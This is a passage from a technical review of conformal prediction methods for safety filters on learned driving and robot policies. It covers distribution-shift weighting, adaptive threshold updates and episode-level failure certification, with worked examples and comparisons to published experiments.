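$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\hat w-w\big|.$$

The last term is the total variation distance between the actual new distribution and the one implied by the estimated weights. Suppose the developers of the bolder car think that fast traffic accounts for a third of its unsafe proposals, when the true share is a half. They then use weights of 2 and 0.8 instead of the correct 3 and 0.6. The bound allows the miss rate to exceed its target by up to 17 percentage points, compared with 33 points without weights.

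As with the earlier total variation bounds, the actual loss can be much smaller. Here, ignoring the shift raised the miss rate by only 6 points.

### When the policy changes the outcome

Reweighting situations can't correct labels that depend on the policy, as in the earlier example where the crash rate for the same manoeuvre rose from 2% to 8%. Taufiq and colleagues deal with this by weighting each combination of situation and outcome:

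$$w(x,y)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Each crash in the old log would count four times, and each safe manoeuvre 0.94 times. But to compute these weights, the developers would already need to know the crash rates under both the old and new policies.

Taufiq and colleagues estimate such rates in a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem with one situation, one action and one outcome. They fit a model of the outcome for each situation and action, then average its predictions over the actions that each policy would choose. The weight for a new situation depends on its unknown outcome, so the method tries a range of candidate outcomes and keeps each one whose score falls below the threshold for that candidate.

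An alternative could be to make the intervals directly from the outcome model. A simulation with four actions and 5,000 calibration cases compared several methods at a target of 90%.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Coverage, largest shift | Interval length, largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted conformal prediction | 90% | 85% | 9.0 |
| Conformal, estimated weights | 90% | 91% | 10.0 |
| Conformal, true weights | 90% | 90% | 9.6 |
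| Outcome model alone | 90% | 87% | 8.3 |
| Reweighted outcomes, ignoring the situation | 89% | 94% | 43.1 |

The estimated weights came from the same imperfect outcome model, but the conformal intervals kept their coverage and the model's own intervals didn't. This suggests the method tolerates some modelling error. The last row shows the drawback of giving every situation the same interval.

In a second experiment, the policies recommended one of five websites, and the outcome was a relevance score from 0 to 4. The largest shift raised the coverage of unweighted conformal prediction to 96%, while the weighted method covered 91%. A filter that ignored this kind of shift would intervene unnecessarily rather than miss more often.

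A bandit problem ends after one action, but the extra crashes came from what the car did after pulling out. To apply this method to the whole manoeuvre, the developers would have to weight the sequence of actions.

### Ratios multiply over a drive

The probability of a complete drive is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state given that action. If only the policy has changed, the starting and next-state probabilities cancel, and the ratio for a drive of $T$ steps is

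$$w(\text{drive})=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The developers can compute this ratio exactly from the two policies, without a model of the traffic, but small differences between the policies compound over a drive. If each action in a particular drive is 5% more likely under the new policy than under the old, the ratio after 200 steps, or 20 seconds of driving, is $1.05^{200}\approx 17{,}000$. To get 90% coverage with a finite threshold for a new drive with that weight, the developers would need about 156,000 old drives with an average weight of 1.

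Most drives have less extreme weights because some of their ratios are above 1 and others are below. In a simple model, each step's ratio in the old data is equally likely to be a fixed percentage above or below 1. The table gives the effective size of a log of 10,000 drives, calculated as 10,000 divided by the expected squared weight.

| Difference per step | 200 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
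| 5% | 6,070 | 2,240 |
| 10% | 1,370 | 26 |
| 20% | 4 | Less than 1 |

A 5% difference is manageable even for a minute's drive, but a 20% difference makes the log unusable for a drive of just 20 seconds. A value below 1 means that the log probably doesn't contain the rare drives that should carry most of the weight. The usual formula, applied to the weights in the log, can then give a figure that is much too high.

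Computing the weighted threshold also requires the new drive's own weight, which is unknown when the drive begins because it depends on the actions the car will take.

### Using only part of the trajectory

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids weighting the whole trajectory. It predicts the *return*, the discounted sum of all future rewards, in tasks with no fixed end. The calibration label combines the actual rewards from the next $k$ steps with a random draw from a learned model of the return, which stands in for all later rewards. The weight therefore needs only $k$ action ratios and a ratio for the state in which the segment starts.

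The method draws old segments at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and calibrates on the resulting sample instead of computing a weighted quantile. It repeats this 50 times in the experiments and combines the intervals. Resampling avoids needing the new trajectory's weight, but it removes the mass at infinity, so every new state gets a finite interval, even if the old data contain nothing like it. The method therefore relies entirely on the assumption that the policies overlap.

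As the calibration set grows, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat w-w|-\sqrt{2L\,\gamma^k\,\bar W},$$

where the weight error is an average over the steps of a trajectory, $L$ is an upper limit on the density of the return, and $\bar W$ measures the error of the learned return model. A larger $k$ shrinks the last term, because the label relies less on the model, but it makes the weights harder to estimate.

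The experiments used simulated data. One task had two states and 400 trajectories of 30 steps; another had continuous states and 200 trajectories of 30 steps. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target for every $k$ from 1 to 5, with and without a policy change, while coverage of the return model's own intervals fell below the target. Intervals grew longer as $k$ increased. Coverage was also near 90% on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill.

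In the two-state task, the largest single-step ratio was 1.5. The weight can therefore reach about 7.6 over five steps and about 190,000 over all 30, so shortening the product greatly reduces the maximum weight even when the change of policy is fairly mild.

This method would probably help less with a typical reachability critic. The two simulated tasks used a discount of 0.8, where seven steps are enough to halve the model-error term. At the discount of 0.98 that Huriot and colleagues used, halving it would take 69 steps, over which a ratio of 1.05 per step would compound to 29. The theorem also assumes that returns have a continuous distribution, which excludes a simple crash indicator, and it applies to sums of rewards rather than the smallest margin along a drive.

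### When the old data chose the new policy

The weights so far apply to a new policy that is fixed before anyone sees the calibration data. But developers often use those same data to update the policy, which causes what Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) call *feedback covariate shift* in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. The old cases $D$ are independent draws from one distribution. They determine a new distribution of situations, $\tilde p_D$, from which the next situation is drawn. The distribution of outcomes in a given situation does not change.

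The shuffling argument still works, but swapping an old case with the new one now changes the policy as well. The weight for case $i$ has to use the policy that the developers would have obtained if the new case had been in the log in its place. If $D_i$ is that altered log, the weight is

$$w_i=\frac{\tilde p_{D_i}(x_i)}{p(x_i)}.$$

The new case uses the policy learned from the actual log.

A log of two manoeuvres shows the difference. Suppose the old car chooses a wide or a narrow gap with equal probability, and the developers update it after two manoeuvres. If both went well, the updated car chooses a narrow gap with probability 0.8. Otherwise, it chooses one with probability 0.2. The old car used a wide gap for manoeuvre A and a narrow one for B, and both went well. The updated car then chooses a narrow gap for manoeuvre C, which goes badly.

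| Manoeuvre | Gap | Outcome | Share, policy held fixed | Share, policy recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wide | Good | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| B | Narrow | Good | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| C (new) | Narrow | Bad | 4/9 | 4/9 |

If A had come last, the log would have contained C's bad outcome, and the car would have chosen a wide gap 80% of the time. Holding the policy fixed ignores this change and makes A seem an unlikely choice, because the updated car chooses a wide gap only 20% of the time. Accounting for the change also makes B less likely to have come last. If C had gone well, the two columns would have been identical.

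Because C's outcome is unknown in advance, the full method recomputes the weights for every candidate outcome. With 96 old cases and 111 candidate outcomes, as in one of the paper's protein-design experiments, a direct implementation would train 10,767 models for each prediction. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, Fannjiang and colleagues need only 97, because the relevant predictions are linear in the candidate outcome. They also point out that the correction is small when changing one case barely affects what the algorithm learns, which may well be true of a policy trained on thousands of drives.

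Developers can avoid these weights by updating the policy only on training data that is kept separate from the calibration cases. The new policy is then fixed given the training data, so ordinary weights apply. But this doesn't fully solve the problem for a safety filter, because the calibration set still determines the threshold, and a new threshold changes which states the car visits.

### Several rounds of updates

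If the developers update the policy after every manoeuvre, each case influences all the later ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, handle this *multistep feedback covariate shift* by considering every order in which the cases could have occurred. The probability that case $i$ came last is

$$\frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(m)=i}\ \prod_{j=1}^{m}p\big(x_{\sigma(j)}\mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(j-1)}\big)}{\sum_{\sigma}\ \prod_{j=1}^{m}p\big(x_{\sigma(j)}\mid z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(j-1)}\big)},$$

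where $m$ is the total number of cases including the new one, and $\sigma$ runs over all their orderings. Each factor is the probability of choosing a situation given everything that happened before it in that ordering. The outcome probabilities cancel because they don't depend on the order.

Now suppose the car updates its policy after each of the same three manoeuvres. It chooses the first gap at random. After that, it chooses a narrow gap with probability 0.8 if everything so far has gone well and 0.2 otherwise. The first choice always has probability 0.5, so we can leave it out.

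| Order | Second choice | Third choice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| B, A, C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| A, C, B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B, C, A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The products add up to 0.80 for the orders that end in C, 0.32 for those that end in B and 0.80 for those that end in A. Dividing each sum by the total of 1.92 gives permutation weights of 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12. The method assigns the new manoeuvre's weight of 5/12 to infinity, so a finite threshold can give at most 58% coverage from these three cases.

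Three cases have six orderings, but 21 cases have about $5\times10^{19}$. The calculation needs fewer terms if the initial cases are independent and the learning method ignores the order of its data. With 32 initial cases, it then needs roughly 52 million terms after five updates and $5\times10^{15}$ after ten. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors for the last $d$ choices. With $d=3$, the tenth update needs about 69,000 terms. In the three-manoeuvre example, $d=2$ gives the exact answer, while $d=1$ gives 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9, which are the weights for a single update.

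The coverage theorem applies to the exact weights, so the evidence for the approximation comes from experiments. In simulated protein design, an algorithm repeatedly chose proteins that it predicted would be bright, measured them and updated its model. With a neural network and 32 initial calibration cases, the approximate weights with $d=3$ or $d=4$ kept coverage at or above the target for all ten rounds. Coverage fell below the target with both unweighted conformal prediction and the single-update weights. In separate experiments, where the algorithm chose the cases with the most uncertain predictions, $d=3$ maintained coverage for 70 rounds.

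The protein intervals were occasionally infinite because the algorithm had moved too far from its earlier data. Prinster and colleagues could keep the intervals finite without losing coverage by restricting how far the algorithm moved.

The title's claim about "any data distribution" is correct in theory, but calculating the exact weights requires the probability of each ordering, up to a common factor. In the protein experiments, these selection probabilities were known because the algorithm selected each protein directly. A driving policy determines only the car's actions, and the next state also depends on the road and the other drivers. If the developers treat each complete drive as one case, the unknown traffic probabilities cancel, but the ratios of action probabilities multiply over hundreds of steps. If they sample one state from each drive, they avoid that product but have to estimate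 how often each version of the policy visits each state.

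## Adjusting the threshold during deployment

The weighting methods require information about how the new data differ from the old, which a driving policy rarely provides. The filter can instead adjust its threshold as the car drives, tightening it after each error and loosening it slightly otherwise. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, showed that a simple rule of this kind controls the long-run error rate for any sequence of data. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the data stream.

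### The update rule and its bound

At step $t$, the filter sets its correction $q_t$ to the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of the earlier nonconformity scores. The running level $\alpha_t$ takes the place of the fixed $\alpha$. Once the new score $S_t$ is known, let $\text{err}_t=1$ if $S_t>q_t$ and 0 otherwise. The next level is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, each error lowers the level by 0.04 and each correct bound raises it by 0.01, so the level stays put on average if one bound in five fails.

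When the level is below 0, the correction is infinite, so the bound can't fail and the level rises. When it is above 1, Gibbs and Candès set the correction to minus infinity, so the bound must fail and the level falls. Each update changes the level by less than $\eta$, so it always stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$.

Adding up the first $T$ updates gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\eta T},$$

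and the limits on the level then imply

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

If the target and the starting level are both 0.2 and the step size is 0.05, the right-hand side is $17/T$. After 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving, the error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 37%. After 1,000 steps, it must be between 18.3% and 21.7%.

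The upper limit is tighter than this, because the level can fall by at most 0.25 from its starting point. The error rate therefore exceeds its target by at most $5/T$, so it is at most 25% after 100 steps and 20.5% after 1,000.

The argument uses no probability, so its guarantee holds even if the threshold affects which states come next. Such feedback can invalidate an ordinary conformal guarantee.

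A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to forecast the volatility of stock prices with a coverage target of 90%. Over moving windows of 500 trading days, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if each forecast had failed independently with probability 10%. With a fixed level, coverage sometimes fell well below 90%, for example on Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis.

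### How a hopeless critic can meet the target

Suppose ice is building up on the road, so that each time the critic overestimates the car's margin, it does so by more than the last time. Every finite correction based on past errors is then too small.

With the same settings, the first six bounds fail and the level drops from 0.2 to −0.04. The correction is then infinite for four steps while the level climbs back to zero. The next correction is finite, but the bound fails, which leads to another four infinite corrections. After 1,000 steps, 204 bounds have failed, so the error rate is 20.4%, just within the limit of 20.5%. But the other 796 bounds are infinite, so the filter never has a bound that is both finite and correct.

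The level recovered each time only because an infinite bound can't be wrong. A rule that ignored the critic could do equally well by giving four infinite bounds and then one certain to fail.

### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

Huriot and colleagues built Adaptive Conformal Filtering on this update. The filter uses the one-sided score described earlier, $S_t=\max\{Q(s_t,a_t)-R_t,\,0\}$, where $R_t$ is the critic's one-step learning target.

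The target contains the smaller of the present margin and the next state's value, so

$$R_t\le(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

If the conformal bound $R_t\ge Q(s_t,a_t)-q_t$ holds, it follows that

$$V(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ B_t=\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)-q_t-(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The filter aims to keep the next state's value above a small positive number $\varepsilon$. It therefore lets the task policy act only if

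$$Q(s_t,a_t)\ \ge\ q_t+\gamma\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s_t),$$

and otherwise hands control to the backup.

Suppose the overtaking car has a present margin of 10 metres, with $\gamma=0.98$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $q_t=1.5$. The threshold is then about 1.8. The critic gives the task policy's action a value of 2.5, so the action passes. The filter predicts that the next state's value will be at least 0.82. If that value is 0.51, the target is 0.7 and the score is 1.8. The score exceeds $q_t$, so this counts as an error and lowers the level from 0.20 to 0.16, even though the next state's value is still above $\varepsilon$.

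The theorem shows that, in the long run, the next state's value is at least $B_t$ on a proportion $1-\alpha$ of steps. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard one.

They first tested the filter on the driving task with disturbed speed and steering, where the car steers around two obstacles to reach a goal. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps, with a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. A low-value step is one where the learned value is below 0.1.

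| Disturbance | Lowest value, fixed | Lowest value, adaptive | Low-value steps, fixed | Low-value steps, adaptive | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.194 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Speed | −0.087 | 0.158 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Steering | −0.277 | 0.000 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | −0.196 | 0.001 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

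The adaptive filter had fewer low-value steps in every condition, and its extra interventions interfered little with the task. Every car reached the goal all five times in every run, with or without a filter.

The harder task, CarGoal, was the one with a series of goals. Each row averages 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps the critic rated unsafe | Backup steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
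| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha=0.5$ | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha=0.4$ | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha=0.3$ | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha=0.2$ | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha=0.1$ | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At $\alpha=0.1$, the number of steps rated unsafe was a seventh of the fixed filter's, but goals fell from 1.16 to 0.80. The goal counts don't follow a clear trend as $\alpha$ falls, so some of that drop may be noise.

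### A better fixed threshold as the rival

These results may be due to a stricter threshold rather than to adaptation itself. Even when its correction is zero, the adaptive threshold is $\gamma\varepsilon+(1-\gamma)\ell(s_t)$, which is at least $\varepsilon$ whenever the present margin $\ell(s_t)$ is at least $\varepsilon$. The adaptive filter was therefore nearly always stricter than the fixed one, and a higher fixed threshold might have given similar results.

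*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for simulated cruise control. Its filter uses one-step predictions from models of the car's motion instead of a safety critic. An episode counts as safe only if the car keeps its required following distance throughout.

They chose a fixed margin on development data and tested it on 180 new episodes. The fixed margin kept 162 episodes safe, compared with 158 for their own adaptive method and 157 for adaptive conformal inference. The 2.2-percentage-point difference between the fixed margin and their method could be due to chance (95% interval: −0.6 to 5.6).

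Their method did better against a less carefully chosen margin, taken straight from the calibration data. In a separate comparison of 2,400 episodes, their method kept 94.3% safe, compared with 88.9% for that margin. But a filter with no conformal margin, which required each action to satisfy its safety constraint under eight different models of the car, kept 99.0% safe.

Higher coverage also didn't always improve safety. Adaptive conformal inference covered only 84.3% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. (The theorem requires that the margin be able to become infinite, but the researchers prevented this by keeping the level from falling below 1%.) Adding a minimum margin from offline calibration raised coverage to 90.8% but left the number of safe episodes unchanged.

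### What Adaptive Conformal Filtering doesn't guarantee

The learning target includes the critic's own next prediction. A critic could output a value of 5 for every state and action, including those in the earlier example of the car that has pulled out too late to avoid a collision.

| Steps before impact | Margin (m) | Critic's output | Learning target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 5 | 5.38 | 0 |
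| 4 | 19 | 5 | 5.28 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 5 | 5.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 5.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 | 1 |

The score is zero until one step before impact. The filter calculates each score only after seeing the next state, so the first nonzero score comes at the moment of the crash.

The experiments have the same weakness, because both tables measure safety by the critic's own values rather than by collisions. If the critic overestimated the value of dangerous states, the filtered car would look safer than it was.

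Huriot and colleagues also misinterpret the theorem. They first conclude, correctly, that task-policy actions leading to a value below $\varepsilon$ make up at most a proportion $\alpha$ of all steps in the long run. The filter passes an action only when $B_t$ is at least $\varepsilon$, so each such case is also an error. They then conclude that at least $1-\alpha$ of the steps under the task policy are safe, meaning that they lead to a value of at least $\varepsilon$, but this doesn't follow.

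In CarGoal at $\alpha=0.1$, the task policy was in control for about 537 of every 1,000 steps. Apart from the short-run allowance, the theorem's limit is 100 errors per 1,000 steps. If all of them occurred under the task policy, its error rate would be 19%. The rate could be even higher on the icy road, where every finite correction fails. The filter hands control to the backup whenever the correction is infinite, so the task policy acts only when the correction is finite. Its error rate could therefore be 100% while the overall rate stayed near 20%.

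Trying to fix this by updating the level only on steps where the task policy acts could leave the filter stuck. If the correction became infinite, the task policy would never act again, so the level would never recover.

The filter also differs from Gibbs and Candès when the level exceeds 1. It sets the correction to zero instead of minus infinity, which is sensible because a deliberately wrong bound would be useless to a filter. But errors no longer have to occur at high levels, so the level can keep rising. This removes the lower limit on the long-run error rate but not the upper limit.

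This can delay the filter's response to a later shift. Suppose the critic overestimates on only 10% of steps during the first 10,000, or about 17 minutes of driving. With a target of 20%, the level rises to about 50. If the road then turns icy and every prediction becomes an overestimate, the level takes about 1,250 steps, or two minutes, to come back down. The filter applies no correction during that time, yet the overall error rate is only 20%. Capping the level near 1 would prevent this.

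In response to concerns about early violations, Huriot and colleagues argue that these violations provide the feedback that makes the filter more cautious. They suggest carrying the adjusted threshold from one task to the next, so that early tasks calibrate the filter for later ones. They also assume that errors in the critic's values tend to accompany real changes in safety.

This defence is reasonable for problems that recur often and that the car can survive, such as the disturbed steering. The backup may still be able to recover when the learned value is low. The defence is weaker for the constant critic, which produces no useful feedback until it is too late.

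### Calibrating decisions by their consequences

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust decisions according to their actual losses, without using prediction intervals. Let $\lambda_t$ measure how bold the filter is, for example the highest predicted crash probability it will allow. The loss $\ell_t$ is between 0 and 1, and could be 1 whenever the car comes within two metres of another vehicle. The update has the same form as before:

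$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\ell_t).$$

An infinite interval is never wrong, but even the most cautious driving can end badly. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the decisions are *eventually safe*. This means that there is a setting $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$ and a number of steps $K$ such that, if the filter stays at or below that setting for $K$ steps, the average loss over those steps is at most $\alpha$, whatever the data. This stops $\lambda_t$ from falling more than $K\eta$ below $\lambda^{\text{safe}}$, and the average loss after $T\ge K$ steps is then at most

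$$\alpha+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda^{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{T}.$$

If the threshold starts at 0.2, and the filter always brakes at a threshold of 0 and takes 50 steps to become safe, a step size of 0.05 gives an extra term of $54/T$, which is 5.4 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

The guarantee now depends on the backup instead of the critic, and its premise is hard to satisfy when the target is low. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $K=50$, a single loss of 1 would put the average at 2%, so five seconds of braking would have to prevent every violation from any state the car might reach. Braking may not be enough if the car is overtaking and already alongside the truck.

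*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) uses the same bound for agents that have to avoid one another.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot crossing a space full of pedestrians, whose movements came from a recorded video. The robot was supposed to keep an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest of four step sizes, the robot hit someone, even though its average distance was 3.3 metres. With the three larger step sizes, it avoided collisions and reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds.

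A planner that used adaptive conformal inference to avoid predicted pedestrian positions took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size tested. Its intervals sometimes adapted too slowly and sometimes grew so large that the robot had to stand still while pedestrians walked into it. An infinite bound can therefore lead to a collision even though it is never wrong. The comparison covers only one scene with one start and one goal, so it gives little evidence of how often either method would fail.

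In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add a conformal correction to a forecast of how close other cars will be, and switch between a fast and a safe driving policy when the sum crosses a threshold. They update the correction instead of the level. If scores lie between 0 and $M$ and the step size is $\eta$, the error rate over any $W$ consecutive steps exceeds its target by at most $(M+\eta)/(\eta W)$. With $\eta = M/10$, this is $11/W$, or about 11 extra errors at most, even after a long accurate spell.

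Huang and colleagues also assume that their policy is eventually safe, but they define safety by the error rate of the forecasts. This assumption is easy to satisfy, because a correction as large as the largest possible score can't fail, whichever policy is driving. We therefore can't infer anything about collisions from it. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't provide guarantees for individual steps and needs the true outcomes within a limited time.

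The filter was tested on a simulated highway, where each run lasted 40 seconds unless the car crashed. The policies were trained at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, and the limit was then raised to 40. The fast policy drove at 35 metres per second and lasted an average of 19.4 seconds, while the switching policy drove at 24 and lasted 37.8. The switching policy still crashed in some runs, after which it could not adapt.

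They also gave the correction to a reinforcement learning policy as an extra input, but that policy lasted only 25.0 seconds. The researchers suspect that corrections were always small during training, so the policy never learned how to respond to large ones.

*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) applies the adaptive correction while a robot is learning how it moves. Its filter limits how quickly the robot's safety margin can shrink from one step to the next, and tightens the limit according to past prediction errors.

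Their theorem states that the constraint holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step. But the proof takes this probability from adaptive conformal prediction, which guarantees it only as a long-run average. The icy road is a counterexample to the theorem because every finite bound is certain to fail there.

In simulation, the method performed much better than its guarantee. A mobile robot went through 10 learning processes of 50 episodes each, with 300 steps per episode, without hitting an obstacle. A long-run limit of $\alpha=0.05$ would have allowed about 7,500 errors over those 150,000 steps. However, the simulated errors were fairly small and regular, and the robot started with a safe data set collected in advance.

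### Rare, delayed and irreversible failures

All of these methods need observed errors before they can adjust the threshold. For example, suppose the developers count only actual crashes as errors when they update the level $\alpha_t$, with a target of one crash per million steps, or about one every 28 hours. They start the level at the target and again use a step size of 0.05.

Each step without a crash raises the level slightly. After 28 hours without one, the level has risen from one in a million to 5%, making the filter far more permissive without any new evidence about danger. A crash lowers the level by 0.05. If the level was near its starting value, this takes it below zero, and the backup has to drive for roughly the next 28 hours. A sensible developer would not choose this behaviour, even if the average is right.

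If the outcome of each decision reaches the filter $D$ steps late, the filter can make up to $D$ further errors before the first one affects its threshold. By the same argument as before, this delay adds $D/T$ to the upper bound. If an overtaking manoeuvre takes six seconds to resolve, $D$ is 60 and the earlier term of $5/T$ becomes $65/T$. After 1,000 resolved decisions, the bound is 26.5% instead of 20.5%.

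Standard adaptive conformal inference also treats every error alike, a problem that Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call "severity-blindness". They replace the error indicator with

$$L_t=\text{err}_t\,(1+\beta c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of any violation, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how much severity matters. With $\beta=4$ and the earlier settings, an error that comes with a violation of cost 0.5 lowers the level by 0.14 instead of 0.04. The filter then stays cautious for longer after a serious violation.

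Adjusting the threshold during deployment helps if the system can leave the safe region and return, as when a car follows too closely and then drops back. It does nothing to prevent the first serious violation. It also does not count violations that fall within the predicted bound, because $\text{err}_t$ is then zero.

A system can't correct its average error rate after an irreversible failure. The upper bound of $5/T$ allows the first six decisions to be errors, and if the first is a fatal crash, later caution can't help the people in that car. Other cars in a fleet could still benefit if they shared the updated threshold, but the guarantee would then apply only to the fleet's average.

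Developers can avoid some of these problems by updating the threshold on frequent, recoverable events such as close approaches. They also need separate evidence of how often those events lead to crashes, and a new policy or threshold can change that rate. They have to test the filtered car on complete drives to find out how often it crashes.

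## Certifying the deployed filter over whole episodes

Most of the guarantees so far apply to a single moment of a drive, but passengers care about the whole drive. A small chance of error at each moment can add up to a large chance of at least one error by the end.

### From one step to 200

Suppose the overtaking car's conformal bound fails with probability 1% at each step, and a manoeuvre lasts 200 steps. The simplest upper limit on the chance of at least one failure is the union bound, which adds the probabilities for all the steps. Here the sum is 200%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%.

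The share of manoeuvres that contain an error depends on how the errors cluster. It can be as low as 1% if the errors all fall in the same few manoeuvres. It is 87% if errors at different steps are independent, and 100% if the errors are spread as evenly as possible, with two in every manoeuvre.

The developers could limit errors to 5% of manoeuvres by requiring much higher coverage at each step, with an error rate of 0.025% for each of the 200 steps. But by the earlier rule for the smallest calibration set, this takes at least $1/0.00025-1=3{,}999$ calibration episodes, because each episode supplies only one score per step. Even then, the bound at each step would be the largest of 3,999 errors. A one-minute drive of 600 steps would need 11,999 episodes.

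### Calibrating on the worst moment

A better method gives each episode one score, its largest error at any step:

$$S_i^{\max}=\max_{t}\,S_{i,t}.$$

The developers then take the usual quantile of these scores. If the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, its largest error is below the quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the bound holds at every step of the episode. Correlation between steps doesn't matter, because the whole episode counts as one case. A 95% guarantee needs only 19 calibration episodes. If the score compares the critic's prediction with what the backup achieves, the developers also have to simulate the backup from all 200 states of each episode.

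The cruise-control study by Zhou and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of coverage can differ. Their filter predicts the next state a tenth of a second ahead and assumes that the car in front holds a constant speed. They set a 90% bound on the prediction error from 500 single steps, then ran 120 episodes at each setting. The last row uses a larger bound chosen by hand. As before, an episode is safe if the car always keeps its required following distance.

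| Bound | Episode length | Coverage of single steps | Episodes where the bound always held | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.092 | 10 s | 97% | 47.5% | 95.8% |
| 0.092 | 25 s | 97% | 0% | 79.2% |
| 0.092 | 50 s | 97% | 0% | 79.2% |
| 0.45 | 50 s | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |

The bound held on 97% of separately sampled steps and throughout about half of the ten-second episodes, but it failed at some point in every longer episode. In each of these longer episodes, the car in front braked at 4 m/s², slowing by 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second, so the prediction was wrong by about four times the bound. The braking started at 8 seconds in half of the scenarios and at 10 seconds in the other half, which probably explains the result for the ten-second episodes.

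The last column also shows that coverage is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Most of the longer episodes were safe even though the bound failed in all of them, because a brief prediction error doesn't necessarily bring the car too close. With the larger bound, no prediction error exceeded its limit, but 7.5% of episodes were still unsafe. When the filter finds no action that satisfies its constraints, it brakes as hard as it can, which may not be enough to keep the car safe. The bound also applies to the errors of one model of the car, while the filter's constraints use other models.

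### A certificate from fresh runs

The developers can estimate how often the filtered car fails by freezing the complete system, running it for $N$ new episodes and counting the failures. This requires no assumptions about the critic, the backup or the method used to choose the threshold. But the episodes must be independent of one another and of the data used to build the filter, and they must come from the conditions the car will meet in deployment.

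Let $p$ be the true probability that an episode fails, and suppose that $k$ of the $N$ test episodes fail. As when certifying a level set, the developers rule out every value of $p$ that would have made so few failures unlikely, meaning that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i}<\delta.$$

The sum falls as $p$ rises, so the values that remain run from zero up to some limit $p_U$. The developers exclude the true value only if the number of failures is unusually low, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. They can therefore claim with confidence $1-\delta$ that the failure rate is no higher than $p_U$. Statisticians call $p_U$ the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound.

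The sum also equals the probability that a Beta$(N-k,\,k+1)$ variable is at most $1-p$, so the lower bound on the safety rate, $1-p_U$, is the $\delta$-quantile of that distribution.

For example, suppose two of 50 runs fail, as happened with one version of the combined highway filter. If the true failure rate were 12.06%, the chances of zero, one and two failures would be 0.16%, 1.11% and 3.73%, which add up to 5%. So the developers can claim a safety rate of at least 87.9% with 95% confidence, although 96% of the runs were safe. With 20 failures in 500 runs, the observed safety rate would be the same, but the lower bound would rise to 94.2%.

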